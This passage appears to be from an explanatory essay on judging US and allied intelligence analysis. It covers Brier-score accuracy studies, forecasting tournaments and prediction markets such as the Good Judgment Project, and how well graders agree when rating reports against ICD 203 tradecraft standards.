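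**Unequal difficulty.** Brier scores depend on the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. The best forecast for a coin toss is 50%, which always scores 0.25. Someone forecasting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace can say one in 13 every time and average about 0.07. The second score is better, but the forecaster who earns it has shown no more skill. Friedman and Zeckhauser would therefore compare only analysts who work on similar problems, just as nobody compares heart surgeons' survival rates with those of orthopedists. They also suggest that independent raters could judge in advance how predictable each type of event is, so that graders could adjust the scores. This adjustment largely answers Smith's complaint about easy judgments, but it makes the scores depend partly on the raters' opinions.

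**Luck.** Friedman and Zeckhauser deal with luck by scoring many estimates, since a bad poker player wins some hands but loses over a long evening. Some scholars object that each intelligence question is unique, so there are no similar cases to learn from. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the grader is evaluating the analyst, not the event. If the same questions kept recurring, agencies could calculate the odds from past results and would not need anyone's judgment.

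That point holds for an office that makes hundreds of forecasts a year. It is less useful to a policymaker with a single estimate about a possible war, who can learn only how reliable the office usually is. The forecasts also need to be reasonably independent. Ten forecasts that all assume a dictator will survive can fail together, and a grader then learns little more from them than from one failure.

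**Warnings that prevent what they predict.** Riehle uses the term "self-negating prophecy" for a forecast that looks wrong because a government acted on it. This problem had already appeared in the validity studies. In a 1955 estimate, analysts suggested that Brazil would move further to the left. Brazil stayed on a moderate course, and the reviewers thought that one reason was a US decision to give it substantial economic aid. The reviewers of ten years of estimates on India noted that some forecasts may have been good when made, but that US policy then changed, perhaps even because of the estimate.

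Friedman and Zeckhauser do not reply to this objection, and it is hard to see a complete answer. Giving separate odds for each policy does not help, since a grader can check only the odds for the policy the government chose. Leaving out every case in which the government acted would remove many of the most important estimates. If those cases stay in, an office whose warnings led officials to stop attacks could score worse than an equally skilled office whose warnings everyone ignored. The problem is probably small for subjects that the customer's government can hardly influence, such as a distant election, and large for terrorist plots.

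**Harm to analysts' incentives.** Scoring might lead analysts to hedge or avoid difficult subjects. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that a proper scoring rule gives analysts no reason to hedge, and that incentives are already bad. Some managers judge analysts by how many reports they publish. An excellent analyst who gets one famous case wrong has no overall record to point to. In a 2010 report by the CIA's inspector general, 51% of the employees who had left or were thinking of leaving cited a lack of appropriate recognition for their work.

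Analysts have also told MITRE that their warnings will come too late if they wait until they are confident. This is true, but the Brier score does not require confidence. If the real chance of an attack has risen from 2% to 15%, an analyst who says 15% can expect a better score than one who sticks to 2%.

Analysts can still choose easy questions when a scoring rule is used. Friedman and Zeckhauser's simplest proposal is for analysts to enter their own main judgments in a database, and perhaps record the outcomes too. An analyst seeking promotion could fill the database with the kind of safe statements that Smith thought worthless. They also mention that a central office could choose which products to track, which would be better if careers depended on the results.

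### Scores for real estimates

The best evidence that agencies can score their estimates comes from Canada. Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, had his analysts use a fixed set of verbal terms and record a number for each, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Customers never saw the numbers, as the psychologist David Mandel explained in Policy Options. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011, using outcomes coded by two experts from outside the division. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the base rate, and they tended to be underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. The study left out about a fifth of the numbered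 forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, and another group because words like "could" were too vague for a number. Counting the vague forecasts as 50% raised the score only to 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which only 2,013 could be coded, and found no sign that easy topics explained the good results.

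A US review had more trouble with unclear judgments. The office that grades American analysis normally leaves accuracy out, but it examined the accuracy of Office of Naval Intelligence products from fiscal 2015. Riehle reports that 87% of the intelligence agencies' judgments about the future "tested accurate" overall, against about 56% of the naval office's. The reviewers also classed 45% of judgments as unclear. With that many judgments left out, the gap between the two percentages could reflect differences in clarity as well as forecasting skill.

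### What an accuracy score leaves out

Much of what analysts write is not a forecast. Of the 3,881 judgments the Canadian researchers began with, a quarter were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, and another 15% were conditional forecasts, of the kind Kendall wanted. The researchers excluded both groups, along with judgments that were vague or had missing data, and scored the remaining 1,514 forecasts, 39% of the original judgments. Some of the analysts whose objections MITRE recorded think that giving policymakers understanding and options matters more than forecasting accurately. Smith similarly thought that a paper could be basically correct even if many of its statements were wrong, as long as it gave the reader a sound picture of a situation.

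The Brier score also doesn't penalize analysts for questions they never considered. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a database of estimates would at least show whether an agency had considered an event, and how early. Graders could then report surprises separately, as the British reviewers did informally in 1951 when they mentioned Berlin and Korea.

The score also gives every forecast equal weight. Suppose an office has made 500 forecasts with an average score of 0.10, and then gives a 10% chance to a nuclear deployment that takes place. That forecast scores 0.81, but the office's average rises by only about 0.0014. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest giving more weight to estimates marked in advance as high priority. This would help when people know beforehand which estimates are important, but they may not. Smith's example of a bad error was a subordinate clause that could easily have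 appeared in a 1958 estimate, assuming that relations between the Soviet Union and China would not change. He doubted that anyone at the time would have questioned it.

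## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets in US intelligence

Anyone who scores finished reports has to work with whatever the analysts wrote, and the Canadian researchers had to leave out most of the judgments they started with. In forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, organizers set the questions first, deciding for example what will count as a coup and by what date, and participants answer with numbers. US intelligence agencies paid for both methods between 2010 and 2020. The forecasts did well on accuracy, but very few reached a finished report.

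### How many opinions become one probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract costs 20 points and pays 100 if there is a coup in Country X within six months, and nothing otherwise. An analyst who thinks the chance of a coup is 70% expects each contract to be worth 70 points, so she buys some. Her purchases push the price up until a colleague who thinks a coup is less likely starts selling. The price at which they stop trading serves as the market's estimate, so a price of 60 points means a chance of about 60%. People who are often right collect points, so they can trade more and have more influence on later prices.

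In a forecasting tournament, participants state their probabilities directly and can change them until the question closes. The organizers score each day's forecast and average the scores, which rewards people for being right early. They must also combine the participants' forecasts. Dropping old forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records usually works better than taking a simple average.

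Some methods then push the combined figure closer to 0% or 100%, which statisticians call extremizing. If five people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them. One simple formula squares the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. This would be a mistake if all five had relied on the same newspaper article, so researchers use past questions to decide how far to push the figure.

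### Three American attempts

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed the Policy Analysis Market, in which participants would have invested in futures on political events. The idea of betting on national security caused an outcry, and the Pentagon cancelled the market in 2003, a day after announcing it (Mandel, 2019, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*).

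The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and its research arm, IARPA, launched the next market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in 2010. It was less exposed to public anger because it ran on a classified network and used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

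IARPA also ran a public competition called the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program from 2010 to 2015. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers and competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won easily. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, put its margin over the other four teams at 35 to 72%.

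### What the Good Judgment Project found

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 volunteers made about 199 events in the first two years of the tournament, from September 2011 to April 2013. All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of how well they did, and the best forecasters appeared on leaderboards.

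IARPA chose the questions. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and another was whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Participants chose which ones to answer, but had to answer at least 25 in a season to get paid.

Mellers and her colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would on the 0-to-1 scale. The volunteers averaged 0.30. Someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53, but anyone who knows that governments rarely fall in a given three months can easily beat that score.

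The volunteers' consistency is better evidence of skill. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed them through the other 174 questions. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on average. Luck would not produce such a lasting gap, and choosing easy questions cannot explain it either, because the researchers compared each person's score with those of others who answered the same question.

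The project also tested what makes people more accurate. It randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to watch for wishful thinking. It also randomly assigned some to teams of about 15 who shared news and criticized one another's reasoning. Both improved accuracy, teamwork more than training. Accuracy also correlated with intelligence and political knowledge, to about the same degree. After the first year, the organizers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams.

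### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post that the project's top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. He attributed the figure to an unnamed participant in the project. The following April, New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) repeated it in a story about a superforecaster who said she usually just did a Google search.

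People who repeat the claim usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the program at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with the classified market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, and found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. But according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, that method combined the forecasts of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, and nobody has data on whether any individual superforecaster did better than any individual analyst. The complete study cannot have been Ignatius's source, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen results from the year before.

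In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the research consultancy Arb concluded that the project's lead came partly from the way it combined forecasts. The project's volunteers did about as well in their own prediction market as the analysts did in theirs, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The volunteers did better than the analysts only when their forecasts were combined using a more elaborate formula, which nobody tried on the analysts' forecasts. Goldstein and his colleagues had also chosen that formula after seeing the results, although they reported that several other methods came within 2% of it.

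The market also may not have measured analysts' expertise. Christian Ruhl, who has written about these programs, pointed out in a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues that analysts could bet on anything they liked, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble as a break from work.

The study shows that a good method of combining public forecasts can beat a classified market by about a third. This suggests that access to secrets gives less of an advantage on such questions than one might expect. But policymakers read reports, not the market's prices, and the study did not examine those reports. Jason Matheny of IARPA told WGBH's *So You Think You're Smarter Than a CIA Agent* (2014) that the method was a complement to existing ones and might not work in every situation. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues still made a bolder claim in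 *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (2021), writing that forecasters with only public sources had outperformed intelligence analysts on the same questions.

### The market against finished reports

Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to compare the classified market with what analysts actually publish. They took 41 reports from 2012 to 2014, each the joint work of respected analysts from several agencies, and turned 99 of the forecasts in them into questions for the market. The reports gave odds in words, if at all, so the researchers needed a way to put numbers on them. They recruited five experienced analysts who had not written the reports. For each question, a reader did four things in order:

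1. gave a personal forecast before reading the report
2. read the report and inferred what probability it implied, ignoring personal opinions
3. adjusted the inferred figure for events since publication
4. gave a new personal forecast

Between one and four of the readers handled each question. The researchers then compared the answers with the market's price on the same day.

The market's probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the outcome, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities readers inferred from the reports. The market had the benefit of later news, because the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. However, its lead was no bigger on questions with a longer delay, and adjusting for recent events cut the readers' error only to 0.394. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports, probably because crowds tend to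 beat experts who have to reach a consensus.

Mandel went back to their data and calculated Brier scores for all four of the readers' answers:

| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Probabilities readers inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred probabilities, adjusted for recent events | 0.238 |
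| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The five readers' first guesses, each made alone, were about as good as the market's prices, so the market's lead over the reports is not good evidence for the wisdom of crowds. The same readers did much worse when they had to work out what a report implied. Some of the error in the 0.252 may therefore come from the difficulty of that task rather than from the analysts who wrote the reports.

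Mandel also doubted that the readers could set aside their own opinions. The probabilities they inferred from the reports correlated at 0.52 with their personal ones, and readers whose own forecasts were accurate also inferred accurate probabilities from the reports. He thought Stastny and Lehner had in effect compared the market with five analysts who weren't using it.

Lehner and Stastny replied that some correlation is inevitable. Suppose someone forecasts Toronto's temperature for each month of the year and then copies out the forecasts from a weather website. The two lists will correlate even if the copying is accurate, because both will be high in July and low in January. A fairer test compares how closely readers' inferences match their own opinions with how closely they match other readers' opinions. The average correlation was 0.43 with their own opinions and 0.26 with other readers'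 opinions. The researchers roughly estimated that personal bias explained about 12% of the variation.

This is a good answer to Mandel's point about correlation, but it does not explain why five people working alone did as well as the market. Lehner and Stastny also argued that a report has no hidden "true" probability, so it is fair to judge it by what readers take from it. President Kennedy's misreading of "a fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs supports their argument. But it also means that the study measures both how well the reports communicated and how much their authors knew. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the probabilities that readers inferred were at least 50 percentage points apart. Analysts could prevent much of this disagreement without a market by stating their probabilities as numbers.

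The reports may have helped readers in a way that scoring the reports' forecasts would not measure. In 32 of the 37 cases where a reader moved away from the probability the report seemed to imply, the new forecast was better. Apparently readers learned something from the explanation even when they rejected the conclusion.

Mandel proposed a cleaner trial, in which agencies would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working as usual. Some analysts would answer in the standard verbal terms and others in numbers from the start. He thinks this would be easy if agencies allowed it. Even then, the market's users might have an advantage because they volunteered, chose their own questions and got regular feedback, while most analysts have to write about what their managers assign.

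### Why agencies did not adopt the tools

One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that analysts cited the classified market in just 10 to 20 finished estimates over its life. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from tournament-style polls in finished reports, though agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training materials. The market never had a permanent home. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to IARPA, whose job is research rather than running finished systems.

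To find out why, the researchers interviewed 25 officials and analysts in 2021 and 2022 and sorted their answers into five explanations:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including analysts' career incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the tools' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of using the tools | 8% |
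| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Analysts had little to gain from the prediction market, and it threatened people who had built careers on their expertise because it gave no weight to rank. One interviewee thought middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. One former analyst said he had assumed the market's users were bored people without a real job. No agency was responsible for spreading new methods to the others.

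The lack of interest is more troubling for the accuracy standard, because it came from the people the analysis was for. One interviewee argued that most big foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another said the tools were designed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The first claim is too sweeping, because an official who would evacuate an embassy at 30% needs to know whether the estimate is above or below that. But this precision helps only when an official has a decision of that kind to make, and a market that produces a number for every question does not show which numbers anyone needs.

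Most interviewees who complained of a lack of interest thought a powerful sponsor could overcome it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have a reason to provide it. Sixty percent of all interviewees also favored requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others expected such a rule to lead to box-ticking.

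The percentages are rough. The researchers mostly contacted people who already had some connection to forecasting programs, and Horowitz, one of the three researchers, had worked on the Good Judgment Project. Their key question was how to help new forecasting programs survive, not why the old ones had failed. The 8% for lack of transparency may also be too low. One interviewee said customers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. That sounds like a complaint about transparency, but the researchers discussed it under lack of interest.

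### Can only narrow questions be scored?

Some critics think tournaments reward accuracy on questions that nobody in government would ask. A tournament question has to be precise enough for different people to agree on the answer. When IARPA asked about a "significant" outbreak of bird flu in China, it defined the word as at least 20 infections and five deaths. An outbreak with 19 infections would have counted as a "no", although a health official would hardly care about the difference. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo for the US administration that took office in 2025, argues that IARPA's tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and settle over questions more relevant to policy.

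Vaguer forecasts can also be scored. Mandel and Barnes took their forecasts from ordinary intelligence reports and could code more than half of them. Stastny and Lehner deliberately made 28 of their 99 questions vague, such as whether one group would "seek to confront" another's militia, and the market's administrators settled all 28. The market was more accurate than the inferred forecasts on these questions too. Tournaments have also included conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear device if the United Nations did or did not add names to a sanctions list, although organizers could check only the forecasts whose condition was met.

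A more serious problem is that questions that can be scored may be easier than those that cannot, or just different. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) worried about "apple-orange comparisons" between the Canadian analysts and the experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who scored much worse. Those experts had forecast events up to five years ahead, and often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. The Good Judgment Project's questions typically closed within months, so its success is fairly weak evidence of how far a policymaker should trust a forecast of China's politics in 2035.

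Making a question precise can also change its meaning. Analysts might warn in a report that a country is at growing risk of widespread violence. In Stastny and Lehner's illustration, the matching question is whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people in a single week before a certain date. A reader may rightly conclude that the analysts take the risk of violence seriously, and then put too high a probability on that particular event. This may be one reason the inferred forecasts so often overstated the chances. Readers put 22 events at around 50%, and only two happened.

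A tournament can address this by asking several narrow questions that together cover a broad one. Forecasts of deaths, refugees, defections and ceasefire talks would give a fuller picture of a civil war than any one of them. Someone would still have to judge whether the questions covered what the policymaker wanted to know, because a Brier score measures only the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar and later US plans

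Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. It uses prediction polls, not a market, and officials from across the government take part voluntarily and anonymously. Their only reward is a place in the rankings. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) presents it as a model for the United States. By April 2021 the platform had attracted 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, and by November they had made 19,000 forecasts.

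These figures show that officials like using the platform. The American market attracted about as many forecasts in an average year, but hardly any appeared in a report. Ciocca and colleagues praise the British forecasts' accuracy but give no scores and describe no decision that the forecasts changed.

The National Intelligence Council backed a new US effort called INFER. Its public platform opened in February 2022 with questions about artificial intelligence and other technologies, and its developers planned two more platforms for government staff. Ciocca and colleagues interviewed officials and former analysts, who on average gave a 74% chance that the government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

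Shortly before a new administration took office in 2025, the Federation of American Scientists memo still called for the Director of National Intelligence's office to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, and attributed much of the earlier failure to internal politics. It recommended that officials who would use the forecasts help write the questions, and that the office later review how the forecasts had affected those officials' decisions.

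## Tradecraft: grading how an analysis was made

A reader can judge a report's reasoning on the day it comes out, but a forecasting tournament can't score an answer until the outcome is known. Many of the questions policymakers ask never have a clear outcome. Hospitals also judge surgeons partly by their method, because a patient can die even when the surgeon makes no mistakes.

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) argue in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that tradecraft grades are informative about the quality of an agency's judgments only if different graders apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Researchers have tested the graders' consistency much more than whether good reasoning leads to accuracy.

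### The nine standards

Congress demanded common standards in 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually called ICD 203. Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must be objective, timely and independent of political considerations, and must draw on all available sources. They must also meet nine tradecraft standards:

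1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources and methods, including a source's access, motives and possible bias.
2. Express the uncertainty in major judgments and explain it. Analysts must choose from a fixed set of terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80%, and say what causes the uncertainty.
3. Separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong.
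4. Assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have serious results.
5. Show why the analysis is relevant to the customer, and address its implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, putting the main message up front and acknowledging contrary information.
7. Explain how the judgments differ from those in earlier reports, or say that they are the same.
8. Make accurate judgments and assessments.
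9. Use maps, charts and other visual material where it helps.

Relevance to the customer concerns decision value as much as tradecraft, and accuracy is itself a competing standard. A grader can check the other seven tradecraft standards mostly by reading the analysis.

Critics have called the list common sense, and some say analysts worked this way long before 2004. But analysts may not follow it consistently. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework for probabilities. The same writer added that analysts often use "likely" and "unlikely", which are both part of that framework, so they may comply more often than the tiny percentage suggests.

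### How agencies grade reports

Riehle describes how ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group runs the official grading. Each year the group takes a random sample of reports from across the agencies. Two graders separately grade each report on each standard, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). They then discuss their grades until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result. The group sends a summary of its findings to Congress.

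The graders work from a 26-page rating scale that ODNI has not published. Tim van Gelder, whose research group in Melbourne studied the scale, wrote in 2019 that graders must also comment in writing on each grade and that the results go into a database. ODNI has since lost staff, and *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a broad effort to shrink the office. The cuts may leave fewer people to do the grading.

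ICD 203 also requires every agency to evaluate its own reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency has had a Product Evaluation Board since about 2008. Every six months the board picks reports at random and gives each to two analysts from a different division, so the graders may know little about the subject. The agency encourages every analyst to serve at least once. It publishes the scores internally only as totals, to show where analysts need more training, and does not use them to judge individuals.

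Other programs have been fragile. Riehle revived one for the Pentagon's counterintelligence analysts in 2011, but it faded soon after he left. The CIA has had evaluation staffs since the 1980s, but for decades they showed their findings mainly to a few senior managers. In 2016, with support from the agency's leaders, the staff began posting graded reports on an internal website for all analysts to read. The program met resistance and had largely died out by 2018.

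An earlier attempt ended in much the same way after 20 months. Marchio, in *Review of National Intelligence*, describes a staff of 13 who began reviewing reports from all the agencies in 1974. Their deputy chief had already warned that they were "about as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors" when they judged more than half of one batch of 99 reports "marginal" or "filler", and complained of dubious sourcing and of titles that the text did not support.

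The Defense Intelligence Agency's board probably avoids some of this hostility by not letting individual scores affect analysts' careers, but this also removes most of its power to reward good work.

### Why accuracy goes ungraded

ODNI's graders normally skip the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is so hard to assess. A grader who reads a report within weeks of publication usually can't know whether its judgments are correct.

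Even the directive's wording is mostly about effort. Analysts must make the most accurate judgments possible "based on the information available", but a well-informed analyst can do this and still be wrong. Analysts must also not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of error, and they must write clearly enough that their judgments can be checked later.

The rating scale has four grades, from poor to excellent, for eight of the standards. For accuracy, according to van Gelder, the choices are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These labels describe how an analyst stated a judgment, so an analyst who predicted a coup without qualification could get the top rating even if the coup never happened.

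### Two reports on Country X

Suppose two analysts write about Country X in the same week. A careful analyst puts the chance of a coup within six months at 70%, and a careless analyst puts it at 10%. No coup takes place. A grader might have marked their reports like this:

| Standard | Careful report | Grade | Careless report | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Explains how three sources know what they report, and that one has a grudge | 3 | Cites "a source" | 0 |
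| Uncertainty | Says what is unknown and what would change the odds | 3 | Gives 10% without explanation | 1 |
| Assumptions | States that the forecast assumes the air force stays neutral | 3 | Treats the president's popularity as a fact | 0 |
| Alternatives | Considers whether the troop movements are an exercise | 3 | Considers none | 0 |
| Relevance | Discusses the danger to the embassy | 2 | Mentions the embassy once | 1 |
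| Argument | Clear and well supported | 3 | Clear but unsupported | 1 |
| Change | Says why the estimate has risen from 20% | 3 | Ignores earlier reports | 0 |
| Accuracy | Not graded | – | Not graded | – |
| Visuals | Includes a rough map of the barracks | 2 | Has none | 0 |

The careful report gets 22 points out of 24 and the careless one gets 3. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.49 and 0.01.

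An official deciding whom to trust next time should probably still prefer the careful analyst. One outcome is weak evidence about either analyst, and the careless one has given no reason to expect another success. That would change if the careless analyst still had a much better Brier score after 50 comparable forecasts. The grades would then be missing something important, perhaps a deep knowledge of the country that the analyst struggles to put into words.

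The careful report is also easier to correct, an advantage that neither number reflects. An official who knows that the air force has just joined the plotters can see which assumption has failed and adjust the 70%. Nobody can correct the careless report this way, because it gives no reasons for the 10%.

### Do graders agree?

If two graders give the same report very different marks, the marks reflect the graders more than the report. Researchers measure agreement between graders with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ only because the reports differ, and close to 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and anything higher is excellent.

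Marcoci and colleagues asked 41 postgraduate students in London to grade 27 reports, using a slightly simplified version of ODNI's scale. The reports answered invented intelligence problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. Three students graded each report, without training. The agreement figure for their combined scores was 0.29, which is poor.

The researchers then gave 36 other students a 45-minute exercise in which small groups graded a sample report and settled their differences. Agreement rose to 0.61 for the ten reports that had three graders. Marcoci and colleagues concluded that even brief training helps a great deal, which may be true, but this is weak evidence for it. With only ten reports, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.89. The researchers had also chosen the reports on which the untrained students had disagreed most. Some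 of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would probably have risen in a second round of grading even without training.

The same researchers, working with van Gelder's group, ran a better experiment in Melbourne. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays, all of whom had or were working toward a postgraduate degree, spent four days grading the same 64 reports. They began with two hours of training, in which they practiced on sample reports and discussed their disagreements. Agreement depended heavily on how many graders' scores the researchers averaged:

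| Graders | Agreement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Averaging helps because harsh and generous grades partly cancel out. Dropping the standard on visual material helped almost as much as doubling the number of graders. Three graders reached 0.76 without it, while six using the full scale reached 0.77.

ODNI also uses three graders, but two of them talk until they agree and the third reviews their result, so it does not average three independent scores. Discussion might correct a careless reading, or it might let the more confident grader's view prevail. The experiments don't show which is more common, or how well professionals would agree about real reports. Professionals have more training, but real intelligence problems are messier than puzzles that come with all the necessary facts.

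Poor agreement between graders matters most when an agency judges a single report or analyst. If it averages hundreds of reports to see whether sourcing has improved, most of the graders' random errors will cancel out, but any errors they share will remain. Robert Cardillo, then a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported in 2010 that its products had steadily improved against the standards. Perhaps analysts were reasoning better, but they may also have learned what graders look for.

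### Do the grades measure good reasoning?

Graders could agree perfectly and still reward the wrong things. Researchers would like to test this by comparing the grades with a better measure of reasoning, but van Gelder points out that none exists for intelligence reports.

Marcoci and colleagues used experts' opinions instead. The students' scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.29 before the training exercise and at 0.61 in the group that did it. This suggests that trained graders notice much of what experts notice. However, the experts belonged to the team building the online platform on which people wrote the reports, and were rating one another's work. They had a lot of experience assessing arguments, but the same polished prose may have impressed both them and the students.

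According to Riehle's summary, Thorburn and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion. They define rigor as a combination of logicality, objectivity, thoroughness, stringency and acuity, and argue that ratings based on ICD 203 do not validly measure it. They think no good measure exists yet and that someone should develop one. Their view is compatible with the experiment, since even a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than half of the variation in the experts' ratings unexplained. A list of nine standards can also easily miss something that matters. For example, ICD 203 does not mention analogies. Handy, who recently ran the program that grades tradecraft at the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, warns in *Analogical Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis* that analysts rely heavily on analogies and that choosing a good one is difficult.

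In a discussion afterward, the Melbourne graders explained how a weak report could score well. One said the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", even when the analyst did it badly. Another had given a high score to a report that did not answer the question. Graders also felt they had to penalize effort, since an analyst who stated a probability without explaining it could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake could score lower.

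Van Gelder calls this "box-ticking". To grade the third standard properly, a grader has to work out what the analyst is assuming, which can be nearly as hard as writing the report. A tired grader may just check for a paragraph about assumptions, and analysts who know this will make sure to include one.

Adding up the grades also lets a report with hopeless logic get 21 points out of 24 if it has top marks for everything else. ODNI's scale does not tell graders to add up their marks, but van Gelder suspects that managers want a single number. A rule could require a minimum grade for logic. Marcoci and colleagues tried a scoring system of this kind, which gave evidence and reasoning more weight. When three trained students graded each report, their agreement was somewhat lower than with simple addition (0.49 against 0.61), though with so few reports the difference could be chance.

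Riehle replies that these complaints are mostly about how people carry out the reviews, not about the standards themselves. He says his own program took them seriously and trained all its graders together, though he concedes that training can't completely overcome differences in background. Van Gelder suggests that graders instead start from full marks and deduct points for specific problems. An experienced grader could do this quickly, and an analyst would gain nothing by adding an empty paragraph about assumptions. This method might also make analysts more cautious, since they could avoid deductions by making fewer arguments.

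Josh Kerbel, a critic whom Riehle quotes, worries more about what the standards might lead analysts to stop doing. He asks what happens if the standards become the "be-all, end-all" of quality. He argues that analysts now have more information than they can absorb and have to understand complex systems in which the connections matter at least as much as the parts. He thinks this takes creativity, which by one definition means breaking rules.

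The directive leaves more room for creativity than Kerbel suggests. It requires analysts to consider alternatives and "imagine possible futures", and agencies may apply the standards in a way that suits each product. An analyst with an unusual idea can label it as an assumption and list what would confirm it, which should make officials more willing to consider it. The National Interest's *Better Intel* argues instead that intelligence can never be more successful than the policy it supports, so reformers should look beyond the analysts and their logic. Neither argument settles whether grading discourages originality. The Melbourne graders' complaint about penalizing effort suggests it might, but they were grading puzzles, and nobody asked how the grades affected the writers.

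### Does better tradecraft make estimates more accurate?

Marcoci and colleagues left this question for a later study, and no published research seems to have compared ICD 203 grades with the accuracy of the same reports. In the Melbourne data, the "accuracy" item measured how clearly the writer had stated a judgment. Grades on that item had little correlation with grades on the rest of the scale, but this is only weak evidence about whether well-argued judgments are more often correct.

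Some indirect evidence comes from structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that force analysts to set out their reasoning so that others can criticize it. In one of them, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. ICD 203 requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques" that reveal and reduce bias, and agencies have taught structured techniques for this purpose.

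According to Marcoci and colleagues, Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 core techniques found 45 studies, which covered only six of the techniques. Only three had credible research behind them, and only one had consistently worked in experiments. This does not show that the other 11 fail, because nobody had tested most of them properly.

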